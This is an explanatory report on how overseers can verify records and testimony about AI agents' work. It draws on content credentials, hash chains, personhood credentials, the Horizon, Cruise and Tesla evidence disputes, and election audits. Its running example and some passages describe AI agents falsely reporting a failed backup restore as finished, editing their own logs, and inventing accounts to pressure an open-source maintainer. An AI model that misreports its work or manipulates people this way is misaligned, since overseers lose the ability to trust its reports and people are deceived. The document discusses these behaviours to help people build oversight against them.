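Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted in August that Nikon's service was still switched off. Other companies have gone ahead. Gregory reports that Google builds the standard into its Pixel camera and that OpenAI and TikTok also use it. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system for images from two camera models. As of December 2026, Sony's service covered still images but not video.

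Apple's feature requires an iPhone 18 Pro model, which costs at least $1,199, and the owner has to choose to use it. According to Apple (2026), it was unavailable in China at launch, and customers in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Many news organisations have yet to adopt Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, published answers in July for broadcasters and publishers that were still considering whether to adopt them.

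A credential also has to stay attached to the file until it reaches the reader. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes how hard it was to find even one suitable photograph online with its credentials intact. Nearly all online photographs pass through social media or professional publishing software, and both routinely strip out this kind of data. C2PA acknowledges the problem, which can arise without malice when a platform resizes a picture.

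To measure such losses, Jia and colleagues define the *durability* of a signal as the probability that a reader can still recover it after the file has been distributed in the usual way, given that the reader could have recovered it at the start. Their review gives no measured durability for Content Credentials, so the claim that most disappear is based on experience rather than a count.

The coalition's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository and put an invisible watermark in the picture that links to that copy. Watermarks can get lost too. Jia and colleagues report a test in which a detector found a particularly robust watermark in 99.8% of pictures after an AI model had regenerated them, but in only 36.3% after a model had turned them into video. If there is no watermark, a program can search the repository for a picture that looks the same. Since that search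 finds near matches as well as exact ones, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

The head of operations can avoid much of this because she controls how files reach her. She can ask the colleague to upload the original to a company folder instead of sending it through a chat app that compresses pictures.

### Laws on labelling

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule, so older systems may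 have a later deadline.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that recognises content made by their systems. An amendment postponed these duties from January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data in files from January 2027, and forbids them to knowingly strip it. Camera and phone makers must let buyers choose to embed such data in what they record, on devices first produced for sale from 2028. If platforms comply, the ban on stripping should keep provenance data attached to files much more often.

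These laws do little to establish that a record is true. They affect only companies that comply, and a forger can use a model without a watermark or type a false line into a log by hand. In an August 2026 article on the website Techdirt, Masnick describes how the EU's rules led Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text. A watermark in the agent's report on the restore would establish that an AI wrote it, which the head of operations already knew.

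### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain links each log entry's fingerprint to the one before. The fingerprints normally come from functions such as SHA-256 and are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number of letters in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to 0.

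Suppose the restore failed and the log recorded this accurately during the night. In the morning, someone at the backup contractor changes the second entry to "restore finished".

| Original entry | Letters | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore started | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| restore failed | 13 | 55 | 57 |
| test skipped | 11 | 76 | 82 |

The log still contains 55 beside the second entry, but anyone who recomputes the chain gets 57 and discovers the edit. The contractor can replace the 55 with 57, but then the third fingerprint no longer matches. If he replaces that too, the chain is consistent again, and a check of the log alone finds nothing. The head of operations can catch him only if somebody outside the contractor's reach kept a copy of the original 76.

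Under the toy rule, he could also replace "test failed" with "test passed" without changing any fingerprint, because both have ten letters. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different entries that have the same fingerprint.

Suppose instead that the agent wrote "restore finished" in the first place. The fingerprints are 14, 57 and 82 from the start, and the chain will verify for as long as the company keeps it. The false logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment passed their checks for the same reason.

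*Append-only public logs* solve the problem of who keeps the last fingerprint. The best-known are the Certificate Transparency logs, which record website certificates. Anyone can read them, and their operators should only add entries. Each log combines its fingerprints in a tree, so a reader can confirm that a certificate is among a million others by checking about 20 fingerprints. An operator could still show different versions to different readers, so outsiders need to compare what they have received. A company could protect its agents' logs in the same way by sending the last fingerprint to an outside service every night.

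Certificate Transparency also depends on people to recognise fraudulent certificates. If someone tricks an issuer into giving him a certificate for another person's website, that certificate will still have a valid entry in the log. The log ensures that the website's owner can find the certificate, but she has to recognise that she never asked for it.

### Signing as a person

So far the signer has been a camera or a program. A separate specification, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation sign some of the assertions in a Content Credential. In an early draft, the signature generally indicates that the signer authorised the file's production or took an active part in it. This helps show who is responsible for a picture, but it is not testimony that the signer saw what the picture shows. The colleague's manager could authorise the photograph of the server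 without having been in the building.

If the head of operations wants the colleague to attest to what he saw, the colleague has to write it down and sign the statement. If he also gets a time stamp for the statement's hash at 00:30, and the agent writes its report at 02:00, anyone can later check that he wrote his account first and hasn't edited it since. The time stamp doesn't show whether the statement is honest or correct.

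Sometimes the overseer doesn't know the witness, as when invented accounts pressed the open-source maintainer in AISI's incident. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a partial answer in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, would check that each applicant is a real person and give each person at most one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that he is a person without revealing who he is. Cryptography would give him a different pseudonym on each website, so neither the websites nor the issuer could link his activity. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

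Personhood credentials are better for counting accounts than for finding witnesses. With them, the agent that invented several accounts would have needed a separate credential for each, which makes it harder to fake a crowd. But a person can still sell his credential or let an agent use it, and someone with credentials from three issuers might appear as three people. A credential also cannot show that its holder read the code he recommends, and because the design hides his identity, it would be hard to hold him to account for a false statement.

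The large system in use that is closest to the proposal is World, which predates it and scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. World began signing up Americans in May 2025. The same month, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

### Controlled capture

Human rights investigators faced these problems earlier than most. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Another tool, the eyeWitness to Atrocities app, takes the photograph or video itself and embeds a hash and data about the time and place at the moment of capture. It then sends a copy to a secure store where the user cannot alter it.

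Just Security, a law and policy website, describes eyeWitness as the first tool of its kind to have proved effective in criminal trials. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, and the evidence included photographs from the app. These showed where and when an investigator had photographed an injury or a grave. The court still needed witnesses who could say what had happened there to link the injuries and graves to the commanders.

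An engineer could use an app like this to record physical facts about the backup, such as a disconnected cable. The record would show the time and how the cable looked, so neither would depend on his memory. He would still have to say which server the cable belonged to and whether he had unplugged it himself, because the app would also sign a photograph of a staged fault.

### Privacy, access and unsigned records

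Data that helps a reader trust a picture can also expose the person who took it. WITNESS imagines a filmmaker who wants to send a news organisation footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software supports Content Credentials and asked for her name and email address when she installed it. Masnick, describing this scenario, raises the worry that the credentials could reveal her identity even though she never used AI. The World Privacy Forum adds that systems of all sizes are meant to read, analyse and exchange the standard's data.

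The best reply is that a credential need not identify anyone. Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so the signature does not identify the phone or its owner. InfoQ reports developers' concern that this anonymity depends on Apple's servers. Stripping credentials also protects people, and *C2PA Investigations* describes it as arguably a good default for social media. An engineer who photographs a hidden failure may need to stay anonymous. The overseer then gets a better record but has no one to question about it. The objection is much weaker when the colleague sends his photograph openly, because the company already knows who he is.

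Access is harder to fix. Someone recording an atrocity may have a cheap phone, no connection and no training in authentication. Just Security warns that the least powerful will often be believed least if they must laboriously prove every picture while those they accuse can simply call it fake. Free apps and cheaper devices would help, and the amended California law should eventually make phones that sign pictures more common. But a new phone can't add a capture signature to a photograph someone took last year. Access is easier to fix inside a company, where an employer that wants signed pictures can buy the phones.

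Unsigned pictures may also start to look suspicious. Jia and colleagues distinguish between a credential that never existed, one that was lost and one that is no longer valid, and warn against treating them alike. How much suspicion is reasonable depends on how often genuine pictures arrive with a credential. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of genuine photographs on the internet start with a credential and 20% of those credentials survive. Then 98% of genuine photographs arrive without one. If every fake does too, a missing credential has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which would lower a viewer's estimate of the probability that a photograph is genuine only from 50% to 49.5%.

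Courts have also accepted unsigned pictures that the other side called fake. In a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights considered a photograph of a Russian soldier in front of a column of tanks. A tank's number was visible in only one of the photograph's two versions, and Russia argued that this and other oddities suggested forgery. The soldier had replaced the original on his own profile with an edited copy. In its 2022 decision, the court found that Russia's claims of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the photograph.

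A missing credential matters much more where signing is routine. If the company issues phones that sign every picture, and 95% of genuine pictures reach the head of operations with their credentials intact, the likelihood ratio is 0.05. An unsigned photograph of the server should then lower her confidence from 50% to about 5%. The colleague may have used his own phone that night, so before she accuses him, she should ask him for the original file and look at the server herself.

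## Case reports: machine records against the people who were there

A record can lead an overseer to accuse an honest colleague. The British Post Office accused hundreds of honest people who ran its branches, and courts convicted them on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Two later cases involved cars that partly or wholly drove themselves, and in both, the company under scrutiny held the footage and data that outsiders needed. The practical questions in all three cases are who held the records, what the people present could say, whom others believed, and what finally settled the matter.

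### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches under contract, often alongside a shop. A group of them brought a High Court claim, *Bates v Post Office*. The judge, Fraser (2019), explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* how subpostmasters accounted for the money. Every four or five weeks, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock in her branch and typed the totals into Horizon, which calculated from the recorded transactions what she should have had and displayed any difference.

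Suppose she counted £9,000 and Horizon's figure was £10,000. She had handled the £9,000 herself, but the £10,000 was right only if Horizon had processed weeks of transactions correctly. If it had recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, no money was missing, because the second £1,000 had never existed. She could truthfully say that she had taken nothing, but she could not inspect the software to see where its figure came from.

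She could not leave the question open either, because the branch could not trade in the next period until she had closed the accounts on Horizon's figures. She had to make up a shortfall under £150 with her own money. If it was larger, she could pay at once or "settle centrally", which meant asking for time to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a Fujitsu witness testified that this was deliberate. She could ring a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of her objection. The accounts therefore showed that she had accepted the debt, even if she had disputed it by phone. A click on "allow" can similarly be mistaken for testimony later.

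Fujitsu, which ran Horizon for the Post Office, held the records that could have explained the difference. Subpostmasters could look up their own transactions for six weeks, later extended to 60 days, and print them on till rolls. A single day's roll from a busy branch was so long that one Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show its length. Only the audit data showed which keys someone had pressed, and the Post Office had to request it from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests. So even the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall.

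### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, English law gave defendants some protection against faulty computer records. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act. From 2000 the courts instead applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

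In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to have evidence of a fault without access to the system. A subpostmaster who suspected a bug needed Fujitsu's fault records to convince the court that her suspicion was serious, but she had little chance of getting them unless the court was already convinced.

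Section 69 might not have saved her. It would have forced prosecutors to produce evidence about Horizon that her lawyer could have tested. But that evidence would probably have come from Fujitsu, whose staff regularly blamed users for faults they had not caused. When a company certifies a system it runs, the certificate's reliability depends on the company's willingness to admit the system's faults.

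Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. The conviction figures alone could not rule out that Horizon was creating shortfalls, but a manager who trusted it could take the rise as proof that it was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed.

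A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that end in an accusation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 1,000 closings. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 30, then 80% of the 150 shortfalls are false, even though the software is right in 99.9% of closings. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a Horizon bug. Even if that was true of subpostmasters in general, the court needed to know how likely a bug was among those who had already reported a shortfall.

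### What the *Bates* judgment found

Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its online successor was slightly better but still had many faults, while the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable. Bugs had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on accounts, and Fraser found more.

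He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts from outside the branch, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The full extent of this access emerged because of Roll, a former Fujitsu employee who had worked on Horizon in its early years. By the time Fujitsu's other witnesses testified, they accepted his account, and one confirmed that a transaction inserted this way would look like the subpostmaster's own.

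Nobody could establish how often staff access had affected the accounts. Staff used one especially powerful kind of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but the records rarely showed what they did with it. Fujitsu kept no logs of such users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone signed on and off. In 2011 the accountants Ernst & Young pointed out weaknesses in the controls. So even if most entries were accurate, an entry under a subpostmaster's name was open to the same doubt as a log that an AI agent can edit.

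The subpostmasters' accounts of what happened in their branches turned out to be good evidence. Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals following the correct steps and that the money had "disappeared" from Horizon. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the steps, but his experience closely resembled a known bug. Fraser accepted his evidence and compared the Post Office's repeated denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

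According to Fujitsu's incident files, visiting engineers and even the Post Office's own auditors had also watched such faults occur and ruled out user error. These observers had no debt to explain, so their accounts are stronger evidence than a defendant's. Fujitsu staff still closed the incidents as user error.

The files also contained comments Fujitsu's staff made to one another. In February 2006 one of them wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser considered these files a very good way of getting at the truth. He quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that judges generally find documents from the time more reliable than witnesses' later testimony, especially unguarded internal messages. By this standard, an engineer's private note that a bug exists deserves much more weight than a company's statement to a court that its system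 is sound.

Fraser noted that each subpostmaster had experienced only a small part of Horizon. To explain why their accounts were right, the court also needed incident files, expert evidence and testimony from people who had worked inside Fujitsu. Fraser considered the evidence in several different orders and reached the same conclusions each time. But Fujitsu had held most of the incident files all along, and it disclosed some 5,000 records of known errors only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

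Parliament quashed the convictions with an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, Mayer Brown reports. Some related cases remain unresolved. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support and was still slow to review those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

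### Attempts to change the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as photographs, video, text messages and breathalyser readings. It was concerned partly that a new requirement could slow down the large number of driving and other cases that depend on computer evidence.

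Under the Ministry's distinction, an AI agent's report would probably fall within the reform, and a photograph of a server would not. A fabricated screenshot would be harder to classify because it is software output that someone passes off as a recording. A court might have to decide whether the screenshot was genuine before it knew which rule applied.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment after the debate, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her narrower March version would have let a court admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. For any other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would therefore not have needed to hear from an engineer about every uncontested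 speeding record.

Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the House that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. After meeting the minister, he had the impression that she wanted to deal with the problem through the courts' procedural rules instead of legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment as well, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, suspected that the government had classed the whole question as "too hard to deal with" (Parallel Parliament). The resulting Act is dated 8 May (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026). The presumption was still in force more than six years after *Bates*, though the convictions it had helped to produce no longer stood.

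### Cruise: a true video and a missing sentence

The Horizon records were wrong. In the second case the record was accurate, but the people who presented it left out the most important thing it showed.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her. The taxi had no driver who could have described the second movement to the authorities.

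Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. A 195-page report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired, covers what the officials saw and heard. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, the company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video with nine panes that included the dragging, but nobody from Cruise pointed it out.

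A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full in three of the meetings, according to a passage of the report quoted in The Verge Today's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*. This helps explain why California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that Cruise had not shown it the dragging while Cruise maintained that it had, since both could have been describing the same meeting honestly.

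Nine simultaneous pictures are hard to follow for 45 seconds, even on a good connection. People counting passes in a basketball video often miss a person in a gorilla suit, and officials watching for the first impact could miss what happens after the car has stopped. Someone at Cruise could have told them where to look in one sentence, and would then have attested to the dragging. Playing the video let Cruise say that it had disclosed the dragging without anyone having to say it happened.

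More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. Some of them did not tell the colleagues who had to brief the officials, and those colleagues first learned of it while watching the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Meanwhile, Cruise's leaders concentrated on making sure journalists knew that a human driver had caused the first collision, which was true but gave a badly misleading picture of the whole event.

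Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the oral briefings. Its report deserves some caution because the company under investigation paid for it, though the findings were unflattering. Smith (2024) observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. He also notes that Cruise did later mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal road safety agency.

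The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, Luu notes in a condensed version of the report. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission then opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported. California's utilities commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties, and when the company offered to settle, the judge told it to attach the law firm's report, according to a filing by Cruise. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false written report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

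That last outcome shows a practical use of written attestations. People can argue for years about what appeared on a screen in a meeting, but anyone can check whether a signed report mentions that the car dragged a pedestrian.

### Benavides: data that no witness could replace

On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides and Dillon Angulo pulled over in Key Largo, Florida, to look at the stars. A Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system left the road at speed and hit the parked Chevrolet Tahoe beside them. Benavides, who was 22, died. Angulo survived, but the last thing he remembers is pulling over, according to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026).

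The driver was making a phone call near the end of a 100-mile commute when he dropped the phone and looked away from the road, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). He could describe what he had been doing, but not what was in front of the car while he looked for the phone. Even a perfect observer in the passenger seat could not have seen whether the software had detected the Tahoe, one of the main questions in the lawsuit against Tesla.

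Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packaged its video and sensor data into a single file, uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to the chronology Electrek (2025) drew from the trial transcript. Police and the victims' lawyers then spent years trying to get the data. A technician at a Tesla service centre told the police investigator that the data copied from the car was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file.

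In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. They took a forensic copy to greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file moments after the crash, according to a *Washington Post* account quoted by FlowingData (2025). The file showed what the cameras had detected, including Benavides, according to the *Post*'s article in The Spokesman-Review.

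According to the law school's account, the data showed that the car had detected it was leaving the drivable road, yet Autopilot gave no alert and the automatic emergency brake did not activate. This indicated that the car had failed as well as the driver, who had looked away. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and argued that its manuals tell drivers to stay ready to intervene, according to Fortune (2025). The jury's verdict against the company was $243 million.

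Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. Deleting a local copy after a successful upload is an ordinary way to free up storage, so the deletion alone does not prove that anyone meant to hide the file. Tesla's failure for five years to produce a file its own server had acknowledged receiving is harder to explain innocently. Either way, the plaintiffs got the evidence because the police had kept the hardware where Tesla could not reach it.

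### Whoever holds the records

| | Horizon | Cruise | Benavides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | Fujitsu, with limited access for the Post Office | Cruise | Tesla, and the police, who had the car's computers |
| What people present could say | "I entered it correctly and took nothing" | Little about why the car moved again | The driver had looked away, and the survivor remembered nothing |
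| What others relied on at first | The accounts | Cruise's partial briefing | An account without the crash file |
| What settled it | Internal files, insiders, experts and the subpostmasters' evidence | The full video and the company's internal documents | Data that an outside expert recovered |

Human testimony was right in the Horizon case, but it did not prevail until other evidence supported it. In the Tesla case, testimony could not have supplied the missing fact. Subpostmasters faced prison on the basis of records they could not inspect, whereas Cruise and Tesla, whose own conduct was in question, controlled the records of it. In every case, one side knew or could find out what the records contained, and the other had to ask for that information.

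None of these disputes involved generative AI. Horizon's false shortfalls came from ordinary bugs, and the Cruise video and Tesla's file were both genuine. Their lesson for AI oversight is mostly about who can examine the system. In the backup example, suppose the contractor runs both the agent and its log. The log lists Friday's orders as restored, but a sales clerk reports that one she took herself is missing. If the head of operations presumes that the log is right, the clerk has to prove a fault in a system only the contractor can examine. It would be much more sensible to open the orders table and make the contractor explain any difference. The clerk's report justifies this as long as it is specific enough to check, even if it isn't conclusive.

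The Horizon case also shows why a log needs to identify who made each entry. Fujitsu's staff could insert a transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's. An agent working under an employee's account can create the same confusion, and the employee may be unable to prove that she did not do what the agent did. The agent might also write the first explanation of the discrepancy, and agents can report falsely on their own work.

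Fraser could trust Fujitsu's incident files partly because nobody would have written thousands of dull, mutually consistent technical notes over nearly twenty years to deceive a court. A language model could now produce such an archive in an afternoon, so volume and consistency are weaker evidence that files are genuine. Old files will remain persuasive when someone independent has held a copy since before the dispute, as the highway patrol held the Tesla's computers. A company that produces an archive that supports its case from its own servers after a lawsuit starts should expect closer scrutiny.

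### Scandals are a selected sample

These three cases became famous because a record, or the way a company handled it, was badly at fault and somebody eventually proved it. They show how a system of oversight can fail, but not how often it does or how often machine records are wrong. When a till log correctly shows that an honest cashier gave too much change, she apologises and the case gets no publicity. Cases where the record was wrong also go uncounted if the person who was right never obtained the evidence.

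When machine records and honest people disagree in everyday disputes, the records are probably right more often. A log can hold the order and time of a thousand steps, which no witness could remember. A friendly remark from a manager can also make a witness more confident, but it has no effect on a log. Branch staff did press wrong keys. A driver asked how long he looked away can only estimate, and he has good reason to hope it was short.

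The *Bates* judgment contains a rough measure of this from the Post Office's own corrections. When Horizon's figures did not match those of a bank or other client, staff decided whether to send the branch a correction, and they sent more than 100,000 a year from 2006. Of the corrections involving the bank Santander that subpostmasters disputed, the Post Office reported that 77% stood and 23% had been wrong. The Post Office was judging its own corrections, so the true share of mistakes may have been higher. But if the figures are roughly right, subpostmasters who objected were mistaken about three times out of four. Those odds are a fair reason to ask a subpostmaster to check her till again, but nowhere near enough to send her to prison.

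## Field practice: audits and inspections that rely on human observers

A subpostmaster could count her cash, but she could not check Horizon's figure against anything that Horizon had not produced. Some institutions are designed to avoid this problem. Election officials keep paper ballots that people can count by hand, and nuclear inspectors go into plants and measure the uranium themselves. Both have people check the evidence firsthand because they don't want to rely on the machine or its owner, and both have done so long enough to learn where this approach fails.

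### Elections that do not depend on software

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election result. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because if it credits a vote to the wrong candidate, there is no other record to check against. A machine that also produces a paper record passes, provided that voters can check the paper and officials can count it.

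Rivest and Wack call a system that passes this test *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without holding the election again. To do that, officials need a paper record good enough to serve as the legal ballot.

Rivest and Wack argue that thorough software testing can reveal a fault but not whether the fault changed a particular election. Testing also misses some faults. One voting system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. Certification establishes that a machine is running the approved software, but that software may contain errors.

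They also opposed a draft rule that would have let a second electronic system, from a different vendor, check the first. The result would still have depended on software. An overseer who asks a second AI agent to check the first one's work has the same problem.

Their discussion of blind voters is also relevant to the backup example. A blind voter may need software to read her printed ballot aloud, so a system that is software-independent for most people may not be for her. The head of operations is in a similar position, because she can see the orders table only through a program. She has more reason to trust what she sees if she signs in from a computer that the agent has never had access to.

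### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Paper ballots protect an election only if somebody looks at them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people read a random sample of ballots and keep going until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe how to run one. The version that needs the fewest ballots, a ballot-level comparison audit, goes like this:

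1. Officials confirm that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the vote. Without good evidence of this, Lindeman and Stark warn, the audit might be "mere theater".
2. They list how many ballots are in each box, so that every ballot has a number.
3. They fix the machine's reading of every ballot, and check that these readings add up to the reported totals.
4. Observers watch them roll dice. A public program turns the result into a list of ballot numbers, and anyone can run the program to check the list.
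5. People fetch those ballots, read them and compare each with the machine's reading.
6. If there are too few matches to stop, they draw more ballots.

At a 10% risk limit, if the sample contains no discrepancies, the audit can stop after *n* ballots, where

n = 4.8 / m

and *m* is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. A ten-point lead needs 48 ballots and a one-point lead needs 480. The number of voters makes almost no difference.

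A sample of 48 ballots could be enough for a whole state. Suppose the machines reported a ten-point win for a candidate who did not win. Misreading one ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, when a vote for one candidate is counted for the other, so the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The probability that 48 random ballots include none of these is at most 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%, which is within the limit.

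People have to check more ballots when they find discrepancies with the machine count. With a five-point lead, they check 96 ballots if they find no discrepancies. If they find one ballot for the loser that the machine counted for the winner, they have to check another 140, because a machine that works properly should almost never make that error.

Some voting systems can't report how they read each ballot. People can then tally the votes in the sample instead, but this takes far more work because the sample has to be larger. If the winner got 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect such an audit to need about 3,860 ballots, whereas a comparison audit, which checks the system's reading of each sampled ballot, would need about 120.

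In a 2011 election audit in Merced County, California, auditors checked ballot readings from a doctoral student's software instead of the official ones. The software read images of all 7,120 ballots, and its readings went online before the sample was drawn so that anyone could confirm they did not change afterwards. Four people each contributed two digits to the random seed, so one honest participant was enough to prevent the others from rigging it. The auditors read 198 ballots, and all of them matched the software's readings. Because the software had found the same winners as the official count, the audit confirmed the official result too.

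Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 with a public roll of 20 ten-sided dice. The audit included the Senate race, which James Talarico had won by 12 points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that sixteen states already use such audits. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes. But a fraction is enough, because a comparison audit of a 12-point race needs only about 40 ballots if they all match, as calculated above. Logan also wanted officials to check who had been eligible to vote, which this kind of audit does not do. Another critic, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, demanded the chain-of-custody records. He has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, but custody of the ballots is also Lindeman and Stark's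 first concern.

### Voters who do not check the paper

An audit can show that the machines counted the paper ballots correctly, but not that the ballots match what voters chose. This is a problem with *ballot-marking devices*, which let people vote by touchscreen and then print a ballot for them to check and put into a scanner. If malicious software prints the wrong name, only the voter can tell, because nobody else knows whom she chose.

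Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether voters would notice if a machine changed their votes. They bought used voting machines on eBay, reprogrammed them to change one of the 13 races on every printed ballot, and set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants believed they were trying out a new kind of voting machine.

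Of the 91 people who received no special prompting, 40% looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. The researchers tried several ways to raise that rate.

| What voters saw or heard | People | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 6.7% |
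| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" | 31 | 12.9% |
| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder that the paper is the official record | 13 | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing the ballot | 21 | 85.7% |

The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern makes sense. Reminders helped more when they came after the ballot was printed and before the voter scanned it. Having a list to compare the ballot with helped most. However, the lists told people to vote for candidates they had not chosen, which may have led some to check more carefully.

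*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) examined whether voters can't spot the changes or just don't try. It found that voters mostly can spot them but mostly don't try. In a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants had to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from, and they made only four errors in 1,440 contests.

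Real voters also tend not to look for long. Observers watched more than 4,000 people vote in Georgia on election day in 2020. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 49% looked at the printout for at least a second, but only 19% looked for more than five seconds. The observers did not know whether the voters who looked would have noticed a wrong name, so the results showed only that some voters looked. Georgia's secretary of state nevertheless said they proved that the system was accurate. An earlier study, which Verified Voting describes, found that about half of voters in a real polling place inspected their ballots, spending an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

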